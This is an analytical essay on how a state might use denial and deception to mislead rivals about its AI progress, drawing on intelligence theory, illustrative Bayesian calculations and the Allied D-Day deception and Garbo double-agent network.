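# Denial and deception: could a state mislead its rivals about its AI progress?

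## What does it mean to hide or disguise a national AI program?

Intelligence scholars use the term "denial and deception" for a state's efforts to control what its rivals know about it. Denial keeps true information from a rival, and deception leads the rival to believe something false. States have long practised both to protect military plans and weapons programs. Examples well known to historians include the Allied effort to mislead Germany about the 1944 landings in Normandy, the Soviet practice of concealment and disinformation known as maskirovka, and India's concealment of its preparations for the nuclear tests of 1998. Governments now compete over artificial intelligence (AI), and a state might want its rivals to misjudge how far its AI work has come.

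### Denial, deception and cover stories

*Strategic Denial and Deception* (Godson and Wirtz, 2000) defines denial as the attempt to block information that an opponent could use to learn some truth, and deception as the effort to make an adversary believe something untrue. A householder who draws the curtains before going on holiday practises denial, because passers-by can no longer see that the rooms are empty. He practises deception if he also puts a lamp on a timer to make burglars think somebody is home.

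Godson and Wirtz point out that a state trying to deceive a rival has to conceal accurate information as well as supply false information. But a state can keep a secret without lying about it. The rival then knows that it is missing something, whereas a deceived rival thinks it has the answer.

When a deception works, the target accepts a cover story, a false but plausible explanation, in place of the truth. Godson and Wirtz reserve the word "strategic" for matters that directly affect a nation's fortunes, the kind a head of government or senior commander would handle personally. Suppose a homeowner paints over a damp wall and tells the buyer that he redecorated for the sale. The paint is denial, and the redecorating is the cover story. The deception is strategic in a small way because it targets the one person who decides, on a matter that could use up her savings. Hiding a single tank under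 netting would not be strategic, but giving a rival a false picture of a country's whole AI effort would be, if the rival's president relied on it to decide how fast his own country should go.

### Compute, training and frontier models

Most of the AI systems at issue are large language models, which produce text, computer code and plans of action in response to instructions. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions or trillions of adjustable numbers set during training. In pre-training, the model predicts each next fragment of a vast body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make its predictions slightly better. Developers then make the model useful through post-training, in which they supply examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to reward the model for completing tasks successfully.

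All of this takes compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Chips differ in how much work they do, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Developers also need compute to run finished models for users. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that post-training took about 5% of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, in early 2024. It projects that this share will reach 55% in late 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. Qian cites these figures in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* to argue that China's supposed wealth of raw data matters less than Americans fear. The figures also mean that an outside analyst who watched only for one giant pre-training run would miss most of what these companies now do with their chips.

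A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time, so a model can drop out of the frontier without changing. According to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Policy article, every model at the very front since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models are a few months behind. Most of the leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them, while the leading American companies mostly sell access and keep the weights private.

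### What a rival wants to know

A country's AI progress covers at least five separate things: how much compute the country has, what its best models can do, which training methods its engineers know, how widely its armed forces and AI researchers use AI, and what its leaders intend. A rival may know a lot about one and almost nothing about another.

Compute is the most physical of these, but even honest measures of it disagree. The US has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, but the gap in spending is smaller. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) describes projections by a research team affiliated with a Chinese think tank. The team found that China would spend about one-eighth as much as the US this year if only the capital expenditure of the big technology firms is counted.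 When it included all domestic AI spending, it projected $220 billion for China and $840 billion for the US, or about a quarter as much. China's spending relative to the US can therefore look twice as large without any deception, depending on what is counted.

Outsiders judge models' abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Across dozens of tests, 80,000 Hours estimates that China's best models match American models from six and a half months earlier. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag may reach nine months. In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily had put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures need not conflict, because a lag in months measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current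 level, while a percentage compares two scores at one moment, and a small difference in score can take a long time to close.

An overall average can also hide progress in the fields that worry a rival most. In November the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and of the House's select committee on China wrote that Chinese models no longer sit safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete tools for breaking into computer systems about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release only five months before. Five months is close to six, so the chairmen were disputing the safety of the lag more than its length. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Carlos Perez, a security specialist at the firm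 TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, that China also runs models it has not made public, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than it looks.

Training methods are harder to see than chips or scores. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind the US, and thirteen to fourteen months behind in a hypothetical world where Chinese developers could not follow American work closely. They follow it through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), published blog posts, stolen secrets and talk at San Francisco house parties. A strong model therefore does not show whether its developers worked out the method or borrowed it, which a rival needs to know to predict their next model. Claims about method can also have large effects. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released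 a model that rivalled the best American ones. According to 80,000 Hours, it claimed to have trained the model for $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

How widely a country's institutions use AI can matter more to a general than how good its best model is. The Cipher Brief notes that armed forces take years to absorb AI, so a lead of a few months in models may mean little on the battlefield. Aaron Estes, a former US defense and intelligence official, told the site that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and ties them into command systems. Benchmarks don't measure these things. The use of AI in AI research is even harder to observe, because it happens inside the developer's own offices. If models do a growing share of the work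 of designing new models, progress may speed up well before this is visible in any product.

A state's intentions are the part of its AI program that leaves the fewest traces. The US intelligence community's annual threat assessment, which The Cipher Brief summarises, concluded in March that Beijing aims to displace the US as global AI leader by 2030. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, argues that American readers mistake such stated ambitions for achievements, and that many still suspect a secret Chinese advantage that benchmarks fail to capture. Her objection is fair for published plans, but it cannot rule out an unpublished one. Promises are also hard to verify. In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as the US treasury secretary recounts in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI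 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chip counts and test scores would not show whether either army keeps to that agreement.

### Five aims

A state could try to mislead its rivals about these matters by hiding that a program exists, hiding its size, understating or overstating its results, or disguising its purpose. Each aim requires a different kind of deception, and there are historical examples of most of them.

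Hiding a program's existence is the most demanding form of concealment. Godson and Wirtz write that the Israeli and Indian nuclear weapons programs benefited from sophisticated denial and deception. A country with famous AI companies could not pretend to have no AI industry, but it might run a covert project alongside them, such as a government laboratory that trains its own models.

A state can hide the size of a program while admitting that the program exists. Germany did something close to this in the 1920s, when the Treaty of Versailles restricted its armed forces. Allied inspectors caught violations, but they did not find convincing evidence of a systematic effort, Godson and Wirtz write, so the Allies accepted a mundane explanation for each violation. One British naval inspector later told his German counterpart that he had not believed a word, but that the Germans had made it possible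 for him to act as though he did.

Understating results means letting rivals think that a state's best models are weaker than they are. A developer that says nothing about its strongest model is practising denial, as companies routinely do for commercial reasons. This becomes deception if the state presents a weaker public model as its best.

A state can also overstate its capabilities. Adolf Hitler, having inherited a military build-up that his predecessors had hidden, exaggerated German strength to intimidate his opponents. A state can even hide and overstate at the same time, for instance by concealing its chips while advertising its models. An inflated estimate does not prove deception, however. In 1957 the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, a figure that proved far too high. Soviet boasts fed the alarm, but the figure came from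 American estimates of what Soviet factories could produce. Godson and Wirtz stress that a government can misperceive a rival without being deceived, through ordinary bias, bureaucratic politics or excessive secrecy between its own offices.

A state can leave an AI program in plain view and mislead rivals about its purpose. In the late 1920s, Germany's "Advertising Squadrons" officially did skywriting but in fact served as the first operational units of its reborn air force. AI suits this kind of cover unusually well because the same chips, and often the same model, can serve a bank, a hospital or a cyber unit. A government could describe a data centre as civilian, and that could be true most of the time.

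### Late 2026 and the older cases

The US and China now have strong reasons to watch each other's AI work and to guard their own. Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November, amid friction over American chip restrictions and after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a scandal with an alleged Chinese spy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A month earlier, Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, had warned AI companies about foreign espionage, according to Frudd, a reporter for The Epoch Times. Beijing has discussed limiting overseas access to its top models, including some "yet to be released" (China Economic Review, *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models*, 2026). In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights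 of models above certain thresholds, though under the draft foreigners could still use the models online and so test them (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*). In the US, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on models that the two companies have kept back, which Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes as reportedly far more capable than the public ones.

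Older cases can inform this rivalry because the people being deceived have changed less than the technology. Intelligence officers still base their assessments on partial evidence, and leaders' hopes and fears still distort how they act on those assessments. The Allied, Soviet and Indian operations are documented well enough to follow step by step, including which evidence the deceivers failed to control and how the other side interpreted it.

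The comparison with past military deception may fail in several places. Analysts can count tanks and missiles in photographs, but a model is a file that its owner can copy, and even its developers learn what it can do only by testing it. Rivals can detect a nuclear test when the ground shakes, but no equivalent event marks the completion of a powerful model. The Allies of 1944 were also at war and could censor their newspapers. Godson and Wirtz observe that democracies use denial and deception mostly in wartime. The AI rivalry is unfolding in peacetime between trading partners, largely inside private companies that want customers and publicity. The historical record is also incomplete, because historians can study only the deceptions that somebody eventually exposed or declassified.

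## How does deception mislead an intelligence service?

To deceive a government, a rival has to change what the government's leaders believe, and those leaders get much of their knowledge of foreign military and technical programs from their own intelligence services. Regens and Vandepeer (2023) point out in *Piercing the Veil of Darkness?* that a deception therefore reaches leaders through the same service that ought to catch it.

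### From signal to decision

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA, traces a deception from the deceiver to the target's leaders. The deceiver's senior decision-maker approves the scheme, planners write a story, and implementers act it out by planting signals, which are pieces of evidence for the target to find. The target's monitors collect the signals, analysts interpret them, and gatekeepers choose which assessments reach its leaders.

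Suppose a state expects an enemy landing. Its officers read in a newspaper that the general most likely to lead the landing is away on other business. They hear little enemy radio traffic, and a photograph shows ships unloading cargo, whereas an invasion fleet would be loading it. Each item proves little alone, but an analyst who puts the three together may well report that no landing is coming soon.

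Many of a deceiver's signals fail because the channel garbles them or the target's analysts miss, misread or dismiss them. The target also receives true information that the deceiver does not control. Daniel and colleagues still concluded that most deceptions succeed. They reasoned that an intelligence service searches hard for signs of its enemy's intentions and the deceiver is just as keen to supply them, so a well-designed story usually gets at least some consideration.

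Getting the target to consider a story is only the first step. The deceiver also wants the target to believe it and act on it in a way that helps the deceiver. Historians often credit a deception with success as soon as the target believes it, although the deceiver has gained nothing by then. If a state persuaded a rival's analysts that its own AI models were weak, but the rival went on spending and building exactly as before, the deception would have achieved nothing.

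### Hiding the real and showing the false

In 1982, Barton Whaley, an American scholar who collected cases of deception for decades, and J. Bowyer Bell listed the basic methods of deception. *Evaluating Deception Theories for Applicability to Cyber Operations*, a recent review of seven theories by Grant and Henderson, summarises their list. In their scheme, every deception hides something real, shows something false, or does both, and there are three ways to hide and three ways to show.

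Masking, repackaging and dazzling are ways to hide something real. Masking puts something between the observer and the object, or makes the object blend into its background, as when soldiers lay cut branches over a gun. Repackaging makes the object look like something else, as the Greeks did at Troy when they put infantry inside a ceremonial horse. Dazzling breaks up the pattern by which an observer would recognise the object. In the First World War, navies painted ships in clashing stripes, so that a submarine captain could see a ship clearly but struggled to judge its course.

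Mimicking, inventing and decoying are ways to show something false. Mimicking makes one thing look like another. *Deception 101* (Caddell, 2004), a primer for the US Army War College, describes how Confederate soldiers in the American Civil War charred tree trunks to look like cannon. Inventing creates a false object from scratch. Before the Allies landed in Sicily in 1943, British officers dressed a corpse as a Royal Marines major and attached a briefcase of false documents to it, and the German high command concluded that the Allies would land in Greece. Decoying draws attention away from the real object with a more noticeable one, as a bird does when it feigns injury to lead a fox away from its nest.

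A competent deceiver usually combines several techniques. A dummy tank in an open field looks suspicious, because an army would normally hide a real one. The deceiver therefore has to camouflage the dummy slightly badly, so that the enemy's photographic analysts notice it and conclude that somebody was trying to hide a real tank.

Misleading material need not be false. Caddell distinguishes fabrication, which is making up information, from manipulation, which is presenting true information in a way that creates a false impression. During the fuel shortages of the 1970s, some American car makers advertised how far their less efficient cars could travel on a full tank compared with smaller, more efficient ones. The distances were correct, but the advertisements left out the size of the fuel tanks. Manipulation is harder to expose than fabrication because checking each statement reveals nothing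 false.

Most of these methods were developed for physical objects. Grant and Henderson warn against applying them directly to computer networks, where an owner can copy, move or delete things almost instantly. Covering a gun with branches hides it because the gun is in only one place, but hiding one copy of an AI model does not hide any others. However, the owner can move a copy far more easily than a shipyard.

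### Confusing the target or convincing it

Daniel and colleagues divide deceptions into two types by their effect on the target. In an ambiguity-increasing (A-type) deception, the deceiver adds plausible possibilities until the target does not know what to believe. In a misleading (M-type) deception, the deceiver makes one wrong answer seem increasingly likely until the target stops considering the others.

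The British used the first approach before the landing in Sicily. Besides planting Major Martin's papers, they threatened several other Mediterranean targets and then staged two postponements of the invasions they had invented. German officers later testified to confusion about both the place and the time. A confused target may wait for better information, which gives the deceiver time, or spread its forces to cover every possibility, which leaves each place weaker. The target will react in these ways only if it takes the false threats seriously, since it can ignore a possibility that would do it no harm.

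The German attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941, Operation Barbarossa, is the standard example of the second approach. Germany could not hide an army on the Soviet border, so German planners explained its presence as an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain. They also exploited Joseph Stalin's expectation that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before attacking. Stalin waited for an ultimatum that never came, and threatened to permanently silence one of his own agents who had correctly predicted the attack. In his study of the campaign, Whaley judged that the Germans had left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong."

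Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) made that state of mind the ideal for all deception, partly to save resources. A planner who goes from three plausible options to nine needs at least three times as much planning, three times as many messages to the enemy and three times as many dummy installations, yet the chance that the enemy misses the real option rises only slightly. Offering two options, the true one and an attractive false one, takes the fewest resources, but an enemy who does not notice the false option has only the true one left to find. Whaley therefore recommended three in practice, so that an enemy who missed the main false option would still face a choice.

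The two types of deception overlap in practice. A deceiver may try to convince a rival of something false but only create doubt, because prudent commanders rarely stake everything on a single forecast. Scholars also classify the same operation differently. Daniel and colleagues find numerous ambiguity-increasing deceptions in the plan that protected the D-Day landings, while Caddell describes the plan as an umbrella for misleading ones. With AI, a state might leave its rival unsure whether the state was three or fifteen months behind, or it might convince the rival that it was fifteen months behind. Convincing the rival would require a far more detailed and consistent story, which a single strong model, released or stolen, could refute.

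### Working with what the target already believes

Stalin's ultimatum illustrates what American intelligence officers call Magruder's principle, that a deceiver will generally find it easier to make an opponent keep an existing belief than to make him change it. The planner therefore starts by finding out what the target thinks, and looks for a version of that belief that would serve the deception. The CIA placed the principle first in a 1980 handbook of deception maxims, which Regens and Vandepeer quote.

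Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who contributed an essay to the volume by Daniel and colleagues, used research on human judgment to explain why deception works. People tend to perceive what they expect, so an analyst who thinks an attack unlikely will see an exercise where a colleague who expects one sees preparations for war. He will tend to do so even after being warned about deception, because he rarely learns from the warning which of his beliefs is false.

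Heuer also found that people trust consistent evidence more than complete evidence. This helps a deceiver, who can much more easily supply five reports that agree than everything an analyst ought to have seen. A genuine set of reports usually contains some that don't fit. People also reason from familiar analogies, whether or not they are the most accurate. Analysts who vividly remember one technological race may judge the next by it, and a deceiver who knows which race they remember can make the new one look much like it.

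Regens and Vandepeer also cite the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued that people accept a statement as they understand it and reject it only afterwards, if at all. If he is right, a tired or hurried analyst will err towards belief. But they also think bias can be useful. A mental shortcut that grew out of evidence and experience can give an analyst an advantage, and an analyst with no expectations would have no way to sort a day's reports. A deceiver needs the analyst to hold an expectation that is wrong, or one that he can make wrong by changing his plans.

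Magruder's principle also limits the deceiver, because he can reinforce only beliefs that his target already holds. Americans hold two conflicting beliefs about Chinese AI. They have concluded from benchmarks that China is some months behind, but Qian reports that many still suspect it has a secret advantage that benchmarks miss. China could easily strengthen either belief, but it would struggle to do so without also giving some encouragement to people who hold the other.

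### A worked example: a rival that looks a year behind

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability from new evidence, shows how much a disguise should affect a careful analyst's estimate. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe a real country.

An analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is level with the frontier and a 70% chance that it is behind. She then sees that the rival's public models look about a year behind the best. If the rival is behind, she would expect to see this 90% of the time. A rival that is level and candid might also look behind, perhaps because it is slow to release its work, but she would expect that only 10% of the time.

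The analyst multiplies her starting belief in each possibility by the chance of seeing these public models if it were true. This gives 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 for a level rival and 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 for a rival that is behind. The probability that the rival is level is now 0.03 / 0.66, or about 4.5%, down from 30% before she looked at the public models.

But the calculation assumes that a level rival would be candid. Suppose it would disguise itself half the time, and that a disguised rival looks exactly like a weak one. The chance that a level rival's models look a year behind is then 50%, the average of 10% and 90%. The analyst's probability that the rival is level becomes 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.63), or 19%. If a level rival would always disguise itself, the probability is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63), or 30%, the same as before she saw the evidence.

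| How often a level rival would disguise itself | Chance that a level rival looks a year behind | Analyst's belief that this rival is level |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 4.5% |
| Half the time | 50% | 19% |
| Always | 90% | 30% |

Deception therefore works only when the target underestimates how common it is. If level rivals routinely disguise their progress but an analyst assumes they are candid, she will put the chance that a rival that looks a year behind is really level at 4.5%, which is far too low. An analyst who knows the true rate of disguise may still be wrong about a particular rival, but her errors won't consistently lean one way. If level rivals disguise themselves half the time, for example, she will correctly believe that about 19 in every 100 rivals that look a year behind are level. If level rivals always disguise themselves and she knows it, their public models give her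 no information, so the rival has achieved denial but not deception.

If she assumes that every rival on a par with her own state hides its progress, a rival that really is behind cannot reassure her by showing its models. Nobody has reliable figures for how often states disguise their technical progress, so in practice she must choose a row of the table by judging the rival's habits and motives.

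The same arithmetic supports Magruder's principle. If the analyst starts with an 80% belief that the rival is level and again assumes candour, the weak public models lower that belief only to 31%, because 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) is about 0.31. She has reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet she still gives the truth nearly one chance in three. A real analyst with that starting belief would probably move even less, if Heuer is right about how people treat evidence that contradicts them.

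### Jones's dilemma

Analysts rarely depend on one source, and the more sources they have, the harder they are to deceive, because any of them may reveal the truth. But the more of those sources the deceiver controls, the more convincing the false story can be. This problem is called Jones's dilemma, after R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the British air staff in the Second World War.

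A deceiver who controls several channels can make a false story look independently confirmed. An Allied deception planner wrote in September 1944 that an enemy acts on a report only when at least one other source confirms it, according to Daniel and colleagues. Suppose five seemingly separate sources all suggest that a rival is behind, and each report is twice as likely if the rival is behind as if it is level. An analyst who treats the reports as independent multiplies the odds that the rival is behind by 32, and her belief that it is level falls from 30% to about 1%. If one ministry arranged all five reports, they are worth no more than a single report, and her belief should have fallen only to about 18%.

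The channels a deceiver does not control can expose him. Suppose a covert project is exposed to ten independent channels, and each has a 10% chance of revealing the truth. The project stays secret only if all ten fail to reveal it, which has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty channels, the probability falls to 12%. To have a 90% chance of secrecy against ten channels, the state would have to reduce the risk from each to about 1%. The risk also grows with the length of the project. If each of the ten channels posed a 10% risk every year, the chance of staying secret for three years would be about 4%.

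These figures are also illustrative, and they depend on the channels being independent. Real channels often fail together. For example, the same security office may guard the buildings and vet the staff, so its competence affects both. If either all ten channels reveal the truth or none does, the chance of secrecy is 90%, the same as with one channel. An intelligence service therefore learns more from a few independent sources than from many that depend on the same informant or satellite.

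The calculation also assumes that every leak exposes the secret, but historically some targets have explained leaks away. Daniel and colleagues distinguish keeping the real plan secret from keeping the deception itself secret, and a deception can survive some leaks of either kind. Dozens of clues to Barbarossa reached the Soviet Union, but Stalin seems to have dismissed them as provocations by Germany's enemies, so they strengthened the false belief they should have corrected. A spectacular leak may be the easiest to dismiss. In one survey of ten intelligence windfalls that reached an adversary, five were genuine and five were plants. The adversary accepted all five plants and rejected four of the five genuine ones as too good to be true. If analysts in the ten-channel example dismissed half of the true reports they received, the chance of keeping the secret would rise from 35% to 60%.

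Whaley also concluded from leaks like these that a deceiver can use the disclosures he cannot prevent, by giving the enemy a false explanation for what it has already seen. He was replying to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who had argued that surprise seldom succeeds on a large scale because big operations are slow and visible. Whaley agreed that such operations are hard to keep secret.

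### What a deceiver needs

Godson and Wirtz name four things that help a deception succeed: a coherent plan, knowledge of the target's outlook, channels, and feedback.

To plan coherently, the state must decide how it wants the target to behave and how the deception will bring that about. It must also predict what the target will do if the deception fails, and planners are prone to wishful thinking about this. Many departments then have to keep their public statements consistent with the cover story while others keep the truth secret. The Allied planner of 1944 and a German general, Hans von Greiffenberg, who reviewed his own side's experience six years later, both concluded that a single headquarters at the top should direct everything. A government that wanted to mislead rivals about AI would need the cooperation of companies that have their own press offices, investors and customers, and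 whose staff change jobs.

Godson and Wirtz include the target's history, its culture and the preferences of its bureaucracies in what a planner should know, along with its current opinions, since all of them affect which false stories will sound plausible. Officials tend to find a story convincing if it would convince them in their own government, so a planner who does not understand the target's government can misjudge what it will believe. Godson and Wirtz add that good planners tend to be people who have escaped the routines of large organisations.

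A state can often deceive best through ordinary contacts. Information that a diplomat, visiting academic or business traveller picks up is more credible when it seems incidental to the visit. The historian Charles Cruickshank, quoted by Regens and Vandepeer, compared the perfect deception to a jigsaw puzzle that the enemy assembles himself, believing he found the pieces by chance. Official media are less useful than they seem. Whaley observed that the BBC would not risk its reputation by broadcasting more than the occasional false item, and that the Soviet and Chinese governments used their newspapers to guide their own officials, who would be misled along with the foreigners. An AI developer that publishes false technical claims has a similar problem, because its customers and recruits would read them too.

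Feedback tells the deceiver how the target has interpreted what it received. Godson and Wirtz argue that without feedback, a state cannot adjust a failing story or switch to a backup, and would be foolhardy to act as if the target had been fooled. Some feedback is public, such as a rival's budget or export rules, but it shows what the rival decided and may not show why. To learn why, the deceiver usually needs a source close to the rival's analysts. Relying on feedback is also risky, because a target that notices the deceiver is learning from its reactions can start to fake them. Daniel and colleagues point out that the two sides then switch roles.

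### How often deception has produced surprise

Whaley studied 115 examples of surprise and deception in war, from the German attack on Liège in August 1914 to the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968. For each, he examined the planning, the leaks, the warnings, what the victim expected and what happened. He concluded that deception almost always succeeds, even against victims who are skilled deceivers themselves. For example, he considered the British masters of deception, yet they believed that Germany was about to invade Britain for more than a year after Hitler had cancelled the plan. He suspected that the country's own deceptions succeeded more through persistence than ingenuity.

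He called the evidence for this conclusion irrefutable, but the way he collected it is a reason for caution. Only six of the cases came to him already labelled as deceptions. About halfway through the research, he began to look closely for deception wherever a source reported surprise, and to follow up even faint hints of it. He also treated very uneven casualties, or results far out of line with expectations, as possible signs of deception. These rules are sensible for uncovering unnoticed deceptions but much less suitable for measuring how often deception works, because they direct the search towards operations that went well for the deceiver.

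Historians may overstate how often deception works if they look for it mainly where there was surprise. Suppose armies attempted deception 100 times and achieved surprise in 60 of them. A historian who searched hard wherever there was surprise might find the deception in 54 of those 60 cases. With less reason to search the other 40, he might find it in only 10. He would then report that deception produced surprise in 54 cases out of 64, or 84%, when the true figure was 60%. Nobody knows how large this distortion is in Whaley's collection. He did include failures, such as the Bay of Pigs landing of 1961. But he finished before Britain and the US began to open their wartime files on deception, and published histories are less likely to mention a deception that fooled nobody than one that won a battle.

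It is also hard to tell whether a deception caused the target's mistake, and better files would not fully solve this problem. Daniel and colleagues think the two most common kinds of deception reinforce what the target already believes or add to doubts it already has. In both cases, the target might have made the same mistake without being deceived. Before the war of October 1973, Egypt and Syria planted signals of calm, and Israel misjudged their intentions. Daniel and colleagues say only that Israel would "perhaps" have felt just as secure without those signals. Magruder's principle, that deceivers should reinforce existing beliefs, makes the problem harder, because the deceiver who follows it best leaves the least evidence of having changed anybody's mind.

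Nearly all of Whaley's cases are battles and campaigns, in which a lie had to last for weeks or months, until the attack revealed the truth. The American atomic bomb, which he lists under Hiroshima, is one of his few cases about a new technology. A state hiding its AI progress would be closer to the United States' position in that case than to Hitler's before he invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and it would have no fixed date after which exposure stopped mattering.

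## How did the Allies mislead Germany before D-Day?

American, British and Canadian troops landed in Normandy, on the north coast of German-occupied France, on D-Day, 6 June 1944. German commanders had expected an invasion since at least 1943, and the Allies could not assemble the force for it in southern England unnoticed, so they made little effort to hide that they were coming. Instead they misled Germany about where and when they would land and how large their army was. Once the troops were ashore, they also misled Germany about whether a bigger landing was still to come.

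A small staff in London that planned deception for the British chiefs of staff drew up the overall plan, Bodyguard, in late 1943. *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001), a paper for the US Air Force's staff college, quotes the plan's purpose as inducing Germany "to make faulty strategic dispositions", which meant putting its divisions in the wrong places. The main part of Bodyguard was Fortitude. Fortitude North faked a threat to Norway, and Fortitude South faked a threat to the Pas de Calais, the stretch of French coast closest to England.

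### What German commanders expected

The Pas de Calais was an obvious target because it offered the shortest crossing and the most direct road to Germany. Many German officers already believed the Allies would land there, so the planners could follow Magruder's principle and strengthen that belief.

German opinion was less settled than this suggests. The Canadian Army Headquarters Historical Section's *The Campaign in North-West Europe* (1951), a preliminary narrative based on German military documents, quotes the reports of Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, who commanded German forces in the west. On 22 May he thought the main threat lay somewhere between the Scheldt estuary and Normandy, or in northern Brittany. A week later he noticed that Allied bombers had hit the bridges over the Seine, the river between Normandy and the coast around Calais, and wrote that this might point to Normandy.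 Hitler had been demanding more troops for Normandy since late April, and on 6 May his operations chief told Rundstedt's staff that the Cotentin peninsula, in western Normandy, would be the first target. The Canadian historians did not know why Hitler was so sure, but they suspected that a German spy codenamed Cicero had tipped him off.

Hitler had not ruled out Calais, however. In late May he told the Japanese ambassador that he expected diversionary attacks in several places and then the main assault across the Strait of Dover. A German leader could correctly predict a landing in Normandy and still keep his reserves near Calais if he thought the landing was a diversion.

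The planners eventually settled on a story in which the Normandy landing was a diversion. An early draft used a false threat to Calais mainly to hide the real preparations. Colonel David Strangeways, who ran deception for General Bernard Montgomery, the commander of the landing forces, objected that German officers would notice how ready the Allies were in southern England. They would then realize they had several weeks to crush the first landing before they had to defend Calais. His rewritten plan presented the army opposite Calais as the main Allied force, and the Normandy landing as a way to draw German reserves away before that army crossed.

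### Imaginary armies

The army opposite Calais was the First US Army Group. The Americans had set it up for administrative purposes, and German listeners had already discovered it from radio traffic. The planners put it in Kent and Essex under George Patton, an American general the Germans rated highly. According to *Agent GARBO*, an account by MI5, Britain's domestic security service, it supposedly consisted of 11 non-existent divisions with 150,000 men. The planners also assigned it some real units. Foreign Armies West, the German army's intelligence section for Britain and America, knew by 22 March that Patton was in England. It took his arrival as a sign that the Allies were replacing inexperienced officers with commanders who had carried out landings before.

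The planners created a Fourth Army in Scotland to threaten Norway. It included some real units, such as the 52nd Lowland Division, but its headquarters and several of its formations did not exist. Double agents reported that the 52nd was training with crampons, as troops bound for Norwegian mountains would. According to Google Arts & Culture's *Operation Bodyguard*, the planners aimed to pin down nine German divisions in Norway.

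By late spring Germany had 13 divisions there, but this is weak evidence that the deception worked. Germany already had 23 divisions in Scandinavia in December 1942, more than a year before Fortitude began, according to German figures reproduced by the Army Headquarters Historical Section. Tavares writes that the German army in Norway had sent its radio-listening units to Finland to work against the Russians, so some of the intended audience never heard the false radio messages. Roger Hesketh, who served on the deception staff and later wrote its history, found no evidence that radio or visual deception had contributed anything.

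The German count of Allied divisions in Britain was badly wrong, as figures that Tavares takes from Michael Howard's volume of the British official history show:

| 1944 | German estimate | Real number | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 55 | 37 | 18 |
| May | 79 | 52 | 27 |

In both months the estimate was about half as large again as the truth.

Foreign Armies West knew that the Allies were trying to deceive it, but it doubted the rumours and trusted the unit counts, which contained the more important lies. In March it dismissed many reports of a postponed invasion as planted. On 5 June, the day before the landings, it described the alternating rumours of delay and imminent attack as a war of nerves meant to dull German vigilance. It relied instead on "the only concrete, but decisive fact", that about 60 formations stood ready in southern England. Part of that count was also an Allied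 invention. The same report described a Ninth Armoured Division moving towards harbours on the lower Thames. This seems to be the British division that MI5's agents had promoted in 1943 as a likely assault unit. MI5 let it fade from their reports after January 1944, and it never fought in France.

### Garbo and the double agents

MI5 could plant these reports because it controlled nearly every German agent in Britain. The first was a Welsh-born engineer codenamed Snow, whom it turned into a double agent at the start of the war. The Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, told new agents to contact the ones already in place, all of whom worked for MI5. Tavares writes that Germany sent 21 agents before its planned invasion of Britain, of whom 20 surrendered or were captured and one killed himself. The historian Christopher Andrew writes in *MI5 in World War II* that 120 German agents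 were turned during the war. A committee of intelligence officers decided what the agents could report. It was called the Twenty Committee because the Roman numeral for twenty, XX, is a double cross.

The most important agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who detested Nazism. The British rejected his offers to work for them three times in 1941. He then persuaded the Abwehr to send him to England as a spy, but he went only as far as Lisbon and wrote his reports there using a guidebook, reference works and a few magazines. He made mistakes, once telling his German controller that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine, but the Abwehr still trusted him. German submarines even prepared to intercept a convoy to Malta that he had made up. British codebreakers read the German messages about the convoy, so when Pujol reached British intelligence through an American attaché and showed it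 his report, MI5 understood how much the Germans trusted him. It brought him to London in April 1942 and codenamed him Garbo.

Garbo and his MI5 case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents with full life stories, among them a Venezuelan in Glasgow and an indiscreet American sergeant. They wrote 315 letters to the Abwehr, averaging 2,000 words each. If the Germans caught a false report, Garbo could blame the sub-agent who had supplied it, and MI5 could invent a fatal illness for a sub-agent who became inconvenient. MI5 says that the Abwehr in Spain received so much from this network that it stopped trying to send new agents to Britain. Those agents might have contradicted Garbo's reports.

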